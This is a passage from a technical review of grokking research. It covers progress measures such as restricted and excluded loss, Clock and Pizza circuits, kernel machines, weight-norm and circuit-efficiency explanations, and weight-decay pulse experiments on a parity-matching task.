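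Dropout, a training rule that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, produced grokking without weight decay. The networks answered more than 99 per cent of test problems correctly, but the strength of their number tables was spread over many frequencies, with a Gini coefficient between 0.19 and 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 in the networks with weight decay. A threshold based on the networks with weight decay would therefore have missed the transition in these runs.

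The closest thing to a check for false alarms is a run with no weight decay or other regularization. That network memorized the training problems and never generalized, and its excluded loss never rose, as expected of a good measure. Weaker weight decay delayed grokking and stronger weight decay brought it forward. These results fit the account of the three phases. But the check is only one typical run, and an easy case, since the network apparently never began to build the circuit. A network that builds part of the circuit and then stops would be a harder test.

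The ablations show that trained networks need the key frequencies, and changing weight decay changes both the circuit and test performance. But Nanda and colleagues did not block or strengthen the key frequencies during training to see whether the transition came earlier or later, so these experiments don't establish the causal link that their definition of a progress measure requires.

They also speculate about why a circuit forms slowly and then takes effect quickly. Each part is of little use until the others work, so the gradient on every part is weak at first. As one part improves, the others become more useful, and all of them grow faster. The same kind of feedback makes the relevant weights accelerate in Barak and colleagues' idealized parity network.

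### From addition to other groups

The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. Another example is the 120 ways to shuffle five objects, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other and, unlike in addition, the order matters. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used such groups to test whether the two measures work beyond modular addition.

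The rotation circuit has a more general version. The network assigns each element of a group a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. Mathematicians call this assignment a representation. To score a candidate c, the network in effect multiplies the matrices of a, b and the inverse of c, then adds up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum is largest when c is the right answer, because the three matrices then multiply to the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations in the plane, so a frequency w is a special case of a representation, and the sum is 2cos(w(a + b − c)).

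Restricted loss is computed using only the representations that the finished network uses, and excluded loss is computed with them removed. On shuffles of five objects, excluded loss fell during memorization and then rose, and restricted loss had begun to fall by the end of circuit formation, before the network grokked. The phases overlapped more than in modular addition, but the same procedure worked on a task with different mathematics and on a network without attention. The measures therefore aren't specific to addition modulo 113.

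This network also shows that measuring only part of an algorithm can be misleading. It used two representations. One is a single number, +1 or −1, that records whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. The network learned it by about epoch 250. The other consists of 4 × 4 matrices, which the network learned only around epoch 50,000. Removing the even-odd representation from the finished network raised the loss only to 0.0006, while removing the 4 × 4 one raised it to 7.23, which is worse than guessing. A researcher who tracked only the even-odd representation would have seen it appear almost 50,000 epochs before the one that accounts for most of the network's performance.

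Chughtai and colleagues trained two network architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found the same general algorithm throughout. The representations varied with the seed, as the frequencies do in modular addition. Across 50 seeds on the group of permutations of five objects, most networks used two representations, but some used more. The team's predictions of which representations a network would prefer were not very accurate.

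Their final figures are also less tidy than those of Nanda and colleagues. For transformers on the five-object shuffles, keeping only the identified representations lowered the average loss from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.4 × 10⁻⁹. For transformers adding modulo 113, it raised the average from 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.021, and for modulo 118, from 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.26. These losses are still far below those of a guess, so the kept representations account for most of the networks' performance, but evidently not all of it. One possible reason is that the team counted only representations that passed a cut-off, which may have excluded weak frequencies that these networks use. One bad run could also have raised the average over four runs. In either case, the usefulness of restricted loss depends on how well the components to keep have been identified.

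### The Clock and the Pizza

A network can also solve modular addition with a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and gave the name Clock to the circuit described above. When they held the transformer's attention constant, it still learned to add, but by a method they called the Pizza.

The network takes the midpoint of two points on a circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3. The midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre. The midpoint of 9 and 9 is 9 itself, which is on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12. In general, each sum has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on.

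The method fails for numbers that lie opposite each other. The midpoint of 0 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums differ. Near-opposite pairs produce weak and unreliable logits. The formulas for one frequency are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. In the network without variable attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits of each isolated circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. Networks make up for the weak pairs by using several circles. Accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

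Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the learned attention each network kept. Networks that kept a lot usually learned the Clock, and those that kept little learned the Pizza. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock. The standard transformer in their tests, which resembles the one that Nanda and colleagues studied, used the Clock. These results therefore don't contradict the earlier analysis, but they do mean that a modest change in design can give a network a different circuit with equally perfect accuracy.

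Restricted loss might not distinguish a Pizza network from a Clock network. The extra factor in the Pizza formula averages 2/π, or about 0.64, over all pairs. Filtering a Pizza network's logits as in restricted loss would remove the terms that vary with a − b and leave a Clock signal at about 64 per cent strength, which would still peak at the right answer. Restricted loss could therefore fall as expected and correctly indicate that the network was learning to add, even if the researcher was wrong about which algorithm it was learning.

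Networks whose internal coordinates do not form circles are a bigger problem. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached 100 per cent accuracy had circular coordinates, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the team left these for later analysis. The percentages probably overstate the difficulty, because the threshold for counting as circular was strict and many of the networks had artificially weakened attention. But computing restricted loss for a network requires first knowing which components belong to its circuit.

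### Kernel machines and supplying the structure early

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found the same kind of hidden progress in a system that isn't a neural network. A kernel machine makes a prediction by comparing a new input with every training example and combining the stored answers according to similarity. It fits the training data exactly, in one calculation, without gradient descent. By itself it doesn't learn which features of the input matter, so the team used a method that repeats three steps:

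1. Fit the kernel machine to the training examples.
2. Measure how sensitive its outputs are to each part of the input, and to each pair of parts together.
3. Stretch the inputs so that the more influential combinations count for more, and start again.

On arithmetic modulo 61, training loss was zero at every round. For the first eight rounds, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss did not improve. The loss on the correct answer alone was also flat, so averaging over the 61 possible answers did not obscure an improvement. Test accuracy then rose to 100 per cent within a few rounds.

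During the flat rounds, the table of sensitivities from the second step became more regular. In the part that links the first number to the second, the entries came to depend only on the difference between them, wrapping around at 61 (or, in a variant, on their sum). Mathematicians call such a table circulant because each row is the previous row shifted by one place, as in (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1). Circulant tables become simple when rewritten in waves. Mallinar and colleagues proved that, in an idealized case, a kernel machine with such tables carries out the same Fourier calculation that neural networks use.

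They turned this into a progress measure called circulant deviation. It is the sum of the squared differences between each entry in the table and the average of its wrapped diagonal, divided by the sum of all squared entries. A perfectly circulant table has a deviation of zero. The measure improved almost linearly through the first ten rounds, while test loss was flat for most of them.

Their other measure, AGOP alignment, is the cosine similarity between the current table and the final one, which is 1 when the two have the same pattern. It also rose steadily, but this is weaker evidence because the similarity has to reach 1 by the end of any run, even one where the network only memorizes. Without a comparison with runs that only memorize, a steady rise is hard to tell apart from that of the step counter described earlier.

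In neural networks with one hidden layer, the measures improved for five to ten epochs while test loss did not. Circulant deviation improved later for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division.

In the more important experiments, Mallinar and colleagues supplied the regular structure in advance. They transformed the inputs with random circulant tables, which contain the wrap-around pattern but nothing else about the task. With these inputs, an ordinary kernel machine generalized better than the one that had to learn its features. A neural network trained on 17.5 per cent of the problems reached 100 per cent test accuracy within several hundred epochs, but with the usual inputs it had not reached it after 3,000. Forcing the table to be circulant while the kernel method was running also made the transition happen earlier.

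This comes closer to testing causation than anything in the original work on restricted and excluded loss, because the researchers changed the structure and the transition moved. It isn't conclusive for ordinary runs, because circulant inputs give the network part of the answer (that the numbers lie on a circle), which should help almost any learner. Still, if the structure had been a by-product of generalization, supplying it early should not have helped this much.

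The kernel results also limit what can explain grokking in general. A kernel machine has no layers of weights for weight decay to shrink, and it has no period of falling training loss. Explanations based on the size of a neural network's weights may be right for neural networks, but they can't explain grokking in kernel machines.

### The problem of hindsight

Mallinar and colleagues describe their own measures, and those of Nanda and colleagues, as "a posteriori progress indicators". Researchers can compute them only if they already have a trained network that generalizes or already understand the algorithm the network will learn.

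Restricted loss depends directly on the finished network. The run with seed 2 settled on frequencies 40, 44 and 53, none of which are among the main run's five. If someone had monitored the seed 2 run using the main run's frequencies, the calculation would have discarded almost everything the network was using, and restricted loss would have stayed near chance level even after the network had learned to add.

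Nanda and colleagues suggest a partial way around this for excluded loss. A researcher can remove each of the 56 frequencies in turn, instead of the known key frequencies, and take the largest resulting loss. They report that the curves looked broadly similar. This version could run during training because it doesn't require a finished network. It still depends on knowing that the algorithm will use waves, which nobody knew about this task until someone had reverse-engineered a trained network.

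Multiplication shows how hard such knowledge can be to come by. The sensitivity table for multiplication modulo 61 looks patternless apart from its division into blocks. It becomes circulant only when the numbers are ordered as successive powers of a suitable number. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3. Multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their positions in this order. This is a standard fact of number theory, but someone who didn't know it could look at the table and conclude that the network had learned nothing.

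In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the Fourier approach overly complex and propose a measure that doesn't need the circuit, the average distance between the internal coordinates of consecutive numbers. It would take little compute, but they state that it changes almost identically to test loss, so it would provide no lead time. The distance also depends on which frequencies the model learns in a given run. On a circle of radius 1, consecutive numbers are 0.76 apart at frequency 14 and 1.98 apart, almost opposite each other, at frequency 52.

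Even with the right frequencies, nobody can tell from these curves when the transition will happen, as Nanda and colleagues concede. There was no known value of restricted loss at which test loss had to drop, and the worked example suggests why. The answer changes when the circuit outweighs the interference, but restricted loss leaves out the interference by design. In the example, an interference of 4 requires a circuit strength of 2.21, and an interference of 8 would require 4.42. Restricted loss at the transition would be 0.39 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

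## Weight norm as a signal of delayed generalization

Researchers can compute the weight norm from a single checkpoint without knowing anything about the circuit, so it avoids the problem of hindsight. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A network with three weights of 3, 4 and 12 has a norm of 13.

Weight decay, which acts directly on the weight norm, makes grokking happen earlier, and in the main run of Nanda and colleagues the norm fell sharply together with test loss. These were good reasons to expect the norm to track generalization. Perhaps networks generalize once their weights become small enough.

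### A range of norms that generalize

Liu and colleagues tested this idea in "Omnigrok". They trained networks at many different fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm constant. On small training sets, training loss was high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones. Test loss was lowest in a limited range of norms and rose on both sides. Above that range, a network can fit its training examples in many ways that fail on other examples.

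This would explain the delay. A network that starts with large weights quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data. The gradient of the training loss is then almost zero, so only weight decay still moves the weights. If the starting norm is w₀ and weight decay has strength γ, the norm after time t is about w₀e^(−γt). It reaches the good value w_c at

t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

A network that starts at twice the good norm takes 0.69/γ to reach it, where γ is the weight decay, and one that starts at nine times the norm takes 2.2/γ. Halving the weight decay doubles both times.

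The team first checked this on an artificial task, in which a small network learned to copy a fixed network of the same design from 100 examples. When the learner's starting weights were half the usual size, it generalized quickly at every level of weight decay. When they were twice the usual size, it never generalized without weight decay, generalized late with a weight decay of 0.03, and much sooner with a weight decay of 1. Weight decay did not change how long the learner took to reach 95 per cent accuracy on the training examples, but the time to reach 95 per cent on test examples was inversely proportional to weight decay.

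They then produced delays on ordinary data by enlarging the starting weights and shrinking the training set:

| Data | Training examples | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,000 of 60,000 | several times the usual size, 9 in one set of runs | fits quickly, test accuracy rises much later |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 1,000 | 6 times the usual size | fits within 100 steps, test accuracy starts rising around step 1,000 |
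| QM9 (molecules) | 200 | 3 times the usual size | test loss drops around step 10,000 |

The delay disappeared with starting weights of the usual size. The rise on film reviews was also less sharp than in arithmetic tasks.

Networks learning modular addition generalize late even with ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the way the network represents numbers. With a poor representation, the rest of the network has to sort on the order of p² problems for a modulus of p, while a good representation reduces this to about p and requires smaller weights. Starting weights that suit the poor representation are therefore too large for the good one.

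In the most important experiment, the team trained a network on modular addition while holding the weight norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value. Training and test accuracy rose almost together, which is direct evidence that the norm affects the delay in generalization. But because the norm was constant throughout the run, monitoring it would not have shown how much progress the network had made in learning the task.

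The timing formula also doesn't fully explain the delay. For modular addition, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay over about two orders of magnitude, but some seeds consistently took longer than others. At the settings Nanda and colleagues used, weight decay alone would halve the norm in about 700 steps, but their network took some 10,000 to generalize. Liu and colleagues suggest that training loss starts to counteract weight decay as the weights shrink, and that the network then moves slowly along the boundary where the two nearly balance while its representation improves. The norm is a poor measure of that improvement.

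### Why a generalizing circuit can need smaller weights

"Omnigrok" doesn't explain in terms of circuits why a solution with smaller weights should generalize. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed that some circuits produce the same logits as others with a smaller weight norm, and called these circuits more efficient. A network that already answers every training example correctly can lower its loss further by enlarging its logits, but this usually requires larger weights, which weight decay opposes. If two circuits both give the correct training answers, the network can reduce the sum of its loss and the weight decay penalty by relying more on the efficient one. Grokking follows if the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one but takes longer to learn.

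In an example based on the settings of the simulation, each circuit at strength 1 adds 1 to the correct logit on training problems. The generalizing circuit needs a norm of 1 to do this, and the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 2. On unseen problems, the memorizing circuit adds its strength to the logit of a wrong answer instead.

Making a circuit stronger takes less than a proportional increase in its weights, because the effects of several layers multiply. Varma and colleagues model this by giving a circuit of strength s a norm of s^(1/κ)P, where P is its norm at strength 1. With their value of κ = 1.2, the squared norm is s^(5/3)P². Suppose there are 113 possible answers and the two strengths always add up to 9:

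| Generalizing strength | Memorizing strength | Total weight norm | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 12.5 | 0.014 | 9.01 |
| 3 | 6 | 9.2 | 0.014 | 3.28 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 0.014 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 3 | 6.7 | 0.014 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 1 | 6.0 | 0.014 | 0.04 |

Training loss is the same in every row, but the norm falls by half. The network's answer on unseen problems changes at the third row, after about 70 per cent of that fall. In a network like this, the norm would be a useful progress measure.

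When κ is below 2, the mixture with the lowest weight norm still contains some memorization. The best strength for each circuit is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), which here is P⁻³, so doubling P divides the strength by eight. When κ is 2 or more, the solution with the lowest weight norm uses only the more efficient circuit.

In the simulation, Varma and colleagues made the generalizing circuit learn more slowly than the memorizing circuit, and test loss fell after a delay. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the delay vanished. When the generalizing circuit was less efficient, it never grew and test loss stayed high. The simulated circuits were lookup tables with adjustable strengths, so these results show that the explanation is coherent but don't establish that real networks work this way.

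### The critical dataset size

Varying the amount of training data makes the theory easier to test. A generalizing circuit already gives the right answer to new examples, so adding them to the training set shouldn't increase the weight norm it needs, whereas a memorizing circuit needs more norm to store each one. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

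Varma and colleagues measured the weight norm that memorizing and generalizing networks need to produce logits of a given size on addition modulo 113. They trained on random answers to get networks that could only memorize. They used large training sets to get networks that relied almost entirely on the generalizing circuit, and checked that over 95 per cent of the logits' size came from the wave pattern described earlier. The memorizing networks needed larger norms to produce the same logits as the training set grew, while the generalizing networks did not. The norm needed varied a lot between seeds, perhaps because some key frequencies are more efficient than others.

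The theory also predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalize. If a network that generalizes continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorization becomes the more efficient solution. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking and found it by training networks on the full table and then on small parts of it. Final test accuracy dropped sharply, from near perfect to near zero, once the reduced set was small enough. As the theory predicted, the strength of weight decay had almost no effect on the size at which accuracy dropped, because it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. They also saw ungrokking on other arithmetic and permutation tasks, and on most of them the size at which it occurred was again independent of weight decay.

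Under the theory, a network trained near the critical dataset size could end up with a mixture of circuits, and its test accuracy could rise late and only to a middling level, which is called semi-grokking. The team trained 200 networks, ten at each of twenty dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least six clearly ended in semi-grokking, one with a test accuracy of 83 per cent. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

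Six out of 200 is modest support, especially since the theory didn't require semi-grokking to happen. Ungrokking is much better evidence. But a single critical dataset size is too simple an explanation, because networks trained from scratch reached about 70 per cent accuracy with about 2,000 examples, while ungrokking networks kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. The circuit a network ends up with depends on its training history as well as on the weight norm each circuit needs.

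### Output scale has the same effect

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that large starting weights matter only because they slow the learning of internal features. In lazy training, a network fits the data through small changes to its weights, while its features stay close to their random starting state. In rich training, the features change to suit the task. On this account, grokking occurs when a network first fits its training data lazily and learns useful features later.

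Researchers can make a network lazy without changing its weight norm, for example by multiplying its output by 100. A weight change a hundredth as large then has roughly the same effect on the output, so the network can fit the training examples before its features change much.

Kumar and colleagues varied the output scale to separate the effect of lazy training from that of the weight norm. When they fitted polynomials, increasing the scale steadily lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, and a small scale removed the delay. Changing the scale of the outputs or labels affected the learning curves in the same way as changing the initial weight norm. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the weight norm is "not inherently fundamental".

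The norm arguably still matters, because researchers usually keep the output scale fixed, and the starting norm then affects how lazy the network is. These experiments also changed the scale at the start, so they don't rule out that weight decay influences later training. But they do mean that two networks with the same norm can be at very different stages of learning, so a norm threshold from one setup may not work in another.

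### Delayed generalization with a rising norm

According to Prakash and Martin's *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), Golechha's *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks* (2024) reports delayed generalization while the weight norm was rising, in networks trained without weight decay. If so, a falling norm is not necessary for delayed generalization. Golechha proposed other measures instead, including activation sparsity, which tracks how much of the network is inactive, and an entropy computed from the absolute values of the weights.

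Prakash and Martin confirmed that the norm rises during training on 1,000 MNIST images, and continued training to ten million steps. Test accuracy began to climb quickly after about 100,000 steps and peaked at about a million. It then fell to around 50 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing, while training accuracy remained perfect. The norm rose throughout, so its rise could not be used to tell whether test accuracy was improving or falling.

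Golechha's measures did little better. Activation sparsity also kept rising through the collapse, apart from a small dip near peak accuracy. A similar dip occurred in a run with weight decay, where accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. Weight entropy fell sharply during the collapse, although Golechha had linked such a fall to generalization.

Prakash and Martin favour a measure called α, which describes how quickly the largest eigenvalues of a layer's weights tail off. These eigenvalues measure how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions. Averaged over two layers, α was 4.0 before the network generalized, 2.9 at peak accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse. They treat a value below 2 as a warning. However, α comes from a theory and a software tool that Martin helped develop, and the fit is sensitive to where the tail is taken to begin. *Late-Stage Generalization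 Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) also reports a similar collapse in modular addition, but there α rose above 2 instead of falling below it. Anyone using α as a warning would need to know whether to watch for a rise or a fall on each task.

The norm account can partly explain these results. "Omnigrok" predicts poor test performance when the norm is too large, so a norm that never stops rising could explain the collapse. Weight decay also reduced the collapse on MNIST, which fits this account. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory depends on weight decay and suggest that gradient descent may favour efficient circuits even without it. But if the weights start out too large, as in "Omnigrok", neither explanation shows why test accuracy first improved while the weights were still growing.

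Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, give an example simple enough to calculate. Each input contains one faint feature that always determines the label and many random features that have nothing to do with it. The model multiplies two weights, u and v, to set how much it uses the faint feature, and has one weight for each random feature. Let θ be the faint feature's contribution to the output and ‖w‖ the norm of the weights on the random features. Test accuracy is

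Φ(θ/‖w‖),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. The total weight norm doesn't appear in the formula.

One of their settings has 400 examples, 360 random features and a faint feature of size 0.01. Without weight decay, their equations give roughly these values as the model learns:

| Contribution θ | Norm on random features | Total weight norm | Test accuracy |
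|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 10.1 | 63% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 13.4 | 99.9% |

The total norm more than doubles as the model generalizes, because u and v have to be large to amplify the faint feature. The norm on the random features falls, but tracking it requires knowing which features are random. A weight decay of 0.001 is enough to keep the model from relying on the faint feature, and it stays at chance. Its norm is then at most about 3, which is smaller than the norm of the model that generalizes.

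This model is much simpler than a neural network, and a defender of weight norm as a signal could fairly object that the model's useful feature is faint by design. In modular addition, the generalizing circuit appears to need a smaller weight norm than memorization does. But researchers can't tell from the norm alone which case they are in.

### The MNIST example under closer inspection

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) question whether the delay on MNIST is the same phenomenon as grokking on arithmetic. They divide a network into an encoder, which turns inputs into internal activations, and a readout, the final layer that turns those activations into logits. To judge the encoder separately, they freeze it at each checkpoint and train a new readout, called a linear probe. They also measure the critical dimension, which is roughly the smallest number of randomly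 chosen dimensions in which a flat boundary can separate the classes. A smaller value means the encoder has organized the classes better.

On modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, the critical dimension fell gradually. Roughly 20 to 80 per cent of the fall on training examples, and 5 to 50 per cent on test examples, came before test accuracy began to rise. This is evidence of hidden progress and against a strict reading of the lazy-to-rich account, in which useful features would start to form only at the transition.

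On MNIST, the encoder got worse during the delay. Probe accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose. The gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for the probe, a sign that the network's readout had overfitted. When Chou and colleagues used ordinary starting weights and the full training set, the delay and these warning signs disappeared. They conclude that the unusual training setup damaged the representation, and that the late rise in accuracy doesn't reflect a gradual improvement in the representation.

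The network ended at around 80 per cent test accuracy, while a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, can reach nearly 98 per cent. That comparison is fair only if both methods trained on the same 1,000 images. The probe results are stronger evidence because they compare the same network at different times.

Liu and colleagues described their MNIST setup as non-standard, and their account predicts that ordinary starting weights will remove the delay, so the new analysis doesn't refute their claim that large weights can cause one. But it weakens the case for treating MNIST as an example of a circuit forming unseen. If the weight norm was falling during the delay, as "Omnigrok" assumes, it was moving in the direction that supposedly favors generalization while the representation deteriorated.

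### What a falling norm can indicate

Once a network fits its training data, a sustained fall in the weight norm is good evidence that regularization is changing the solution, whether through weight decay or some other tendency of training. It isn't evidence that a generalizing circuit is forming, because the network can also find a way to memorize the data with a lower weight norm.

Varma and colleagues followed the memorizing and generalizing circuits in one randomly chosen modular-addition run. The weight norm peaked by about epoch 200, when training accuracy was already perfect, more than 3,000 epochs before test loss began to fall around epoch 3,500. Early in the run, the falling norm did not show that one circuit was replacing the other, because both circuits' logits grew until about epoch 1,500. The network was apparently removing weights that neither circuit needed. The logit estimates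 are imperfect, because the method tends to credit some memorization to the generalizing circuit.

The theory implies that the norm can also fall while a network loses its ability to generalize. In the earlier example, a network that uses only the generalizing circuit, at strength 9, has a norm of 6.2. If researchers then reduce the training set until the memorizing circuit needs a norm of only 0.8 at strength 1, the mixture with the lowest norm gives about two thirds of the total strength to memorization. The norm falls to about 4.3, training loss is unchanged, and the network gets unseen problems wrong.

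Computing a separate norm for each circuit would distinguish these cases, but it requires knowing which weights belong to which circuit. The total norm also does not always change much during a delayed transition, and in the parity-matching task it stays nearly constant.

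## Parity matching: a task where the measures gave almost no warning

The measures from sparse parity and modular addition give almost no warning on the parity-matching task either. Lin (2026) tested them on this task in *Canalization Before Generalization*, an earlier version of Lin and Wang's paper, and proposed a different way to study the plateau.

The network received two numbers from 0 to 47 and had to determine whether they had the same parity, meaning both even or both odd. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed which numbers were even. The training set contained 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs, about 12 per cent, and the test pairs came from the rest. The network had four hidden layers of 128 neurons and one logit, which was positive when the answer was "same".

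Training lasted 10,000 epochs of one step each. In one example run, training accuracy was perfect by epoch 375, but test accuracy did not reach 95 per cent until epoch 9,625.

### Projecting the logits onto a checkerboard

In a table of the 2,304 logits, with a row for each first number and a column for each second number, the correct answers form a checkerboard. This pattern follows from the rule alone, unlike the key frequencies in modular addition, so researchers can compute restricted loss without the finished network.

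Lin's projection measures the strength s of the checkerboard in the logits, which is half the difference between the average logit on same-parity pairs and the average on different-parity pairs. If these averages are 3 and −1, the overall average is 1 and s is 2. Restricted loss is then the loss on the test pairs after setting every same-parity logit to 1 + 2 = 3 and every different-parity logit to 1 − 2 = −1. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after subtracting the checkerboard, which lowers each same-parity logit by 2 and raises each different-parity logit by 2.

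When the overall average is zero, restricted loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the strength of the checkerboard. With no checkerboard, the loss is 0.693, the same as for a coin toss. It falls to 0.644 at a strength of 0.1 and 0.313 at a strength of 1.

Lin also adapted two ideas from Barak and colleagues. One measure is the distance of all the weights from their starting values, divided by the starting norm. The other is the share of activity in the fourth hidden layer that varies as a checkerboard across the table. This is again a Fourier calculation, because a wave with 24 cycles over 48 numbers alternates between +1 and −1, matching the pattern of even and odd numbers.

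### Almost no lead time in four runs

In all four runs that Lin examined, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. Test loss was measured every 25 epochs at that stage, so the warning came only about two measurements ahead, after a plateau of thousands of epochs. Excluded loss kept falling until around generalization, when it rose. The checkerboard share of the fourth hidden layer stayed close to zero until test loss fell.

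Weight movement levelled off early, but this is weak evidence against the original measure. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any single weight, and growth in a few weights can easily go unnoticed in a total over more than 60,000.

Weight decay was also very strong. At Lin's settings it shrinks every weight by 0.5 per cent per epoch, so without updates from the loss, each weight would keep less than 1 per cent of its starting value after 1,000 epochs. Once the current weights are nearly uncorrelated with the starting ones, the distance between them depends almost entirely on their norms. If the norm of the current weights is steady, the distance will be steady too, whatever the network is learning.

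Across 30 runs, the norm stayed within about 4 per cent of its value when the network first fitted the training set. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, by Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, describes a different pattern for small weight decay, in which training first fits the data and then drifts slowly towards solutions with a smaller norm. In parity matching, the norm began a sustained fall only around the time test loss improved. Lin attributes the steady norm during the plateau to updates from the loss, which roughly cancelled the shrinkage.

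### Pulses of weight decay

Lin then looked for changes during the plateau by disturbing the training. The method has four steps:

1. Load a checkpoint from the plateau, including the state of the optimizer and the random-number generator.
2. Raise or lower weight decay slightly for 500 epochs.
3. Restore the usual value and continue training.
4. Record how much earlier or later the network reaches a given test accuracy than it did in the undisturbed run.

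Lin ran ten branches from each checkpoint, raising or lowering weight decay by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25. The usual value was 5, so even the largest pulse changed it by only 5 per cent. Lin repeated this every 25 epochs along the plateau. The example run alone had 331 starting points and 3,310 branches.

Because the pulses are short, they can show when in training the network responds to weight decay in an orderly way. *ILDR* (2026) reports that lowering weight decay to 0.1 and leaving it there delayed generalization to 2.9 times the usual number of steps, but a lasting change like this cannot separate one moment from another because its result combines the effects of all the training that followed.

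To measure how orderly the responses are, Lin took the five increases at each starting point, fitted a straight line to the shifts in the time needed to reach 90 per cent test accuracy, and did the same for the five decreases. The fit is measured by R², the share of the variation in the shifts that the line explains. With five points, randomly ordered responses have an average R² of 1/4, so the corrected score is

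(R² − 1/4)/(3/4).

A score of 1 means a perfect line, and 0 is the average for random orderings. If five increasingly strong pulses bring generalization forward by 40, 90, 130, 160 and 210 epochs, the score is 0.99. If the same shifts come in the order 130, 40, 210, 90, 160, it is −0.24. The score is the same whether the line rises or falls, so readers also need the shifts to interpret it.

Early in the plateau, stronger pulses had no consistent effect on when the network generalized. Later, stronger increases brought generalization forward by more, and stronger decreases delayed it by more. In the example run, this pattern appeared around epochs 5,000 to 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance. Lin reports that it appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90 per cent, a figure based on example runs rather than an average over all 30. Across the 30 runs, the average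 score rose gradually and came close to 1 near the end of the plateau.

Changes in this score were almost uncorrelated with changes in the weight norm (median correlation −0.03 across runs), so the slow drift of the norm doesn't explain when the responses became ordered.

The full experiment covered 70 undisturbed runs and 239,260 branches. Thirty of the runs were on parity matching, 24 on sparse parity and 16 on addition modulo 67. On all three tasks the responses became ordered before test accuracy rose, though the timing differed.

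### What the ordered responses mean

The pulses also affected which solution the network reached. Lin took the weights of a disturbed branch and of the undisturbed run when each first reached 95 per cent test accuracy, and measured test loss at 51 points on the straight line between them. A large rise in loss along this line, called a loss barrier, suggests that the two networks had reached separate solutions. In parity matching, early pulses often led to large barriers, while late pulses led to almost none but still changed the timing. Barriers also shrank with later pulses on the other two tasks, although the effect of early pulses was weaker there.

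In Lin's interpretation, the choice of solution becomes increasingly settled during the plateau, and weight decay then mainly affects how soon the network reaches that solution. Lin calls this canalization, a term from biology for development that becomes harder to divert.

At least part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that an early disturbance has more time to grow. Early pulses could scramble the timing for that reason, and late pulses could look orderly because less training remains. Lin argues against this by comparing the directions in which the weights moved in three runs. After the responses became ordered, the disturbed branches followed nearly the same path as the undisturbed run, but earlier or later. This supports a settled path, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation as firmly as Lin suggests, because the comparison used a two-dimensional projection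 that captured 63 per cent of the variation in direction in one of the runs.

Whichever explanation is right, the ordering can't be used during training to warn that generalization is coming. To learn whether responses are ordered at epoch 5,500, a researcher has to train ten branches until they generalize, which takes thousands of epochs each. Training one undisturbed copy until it generalizes would take much less compute and would show the timing directly. The pulse responses are still evidence about how training works.

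### Selected runs

All the parity-matching results come from runs that Lin selected for a long plateau and a sharp rise. Of 1,000 initial runs, only 177 ended with at least 95 per cent test accuracy. Lin also required at least 5,000 epochs between reaching 99 per cent training accuracy and reaching 60 per cent test accuracy, and at most 1,000 epochs for test accuracy to rise from 55 to 75 per cent. That left 105 runs, and the main analysis used the first 30.

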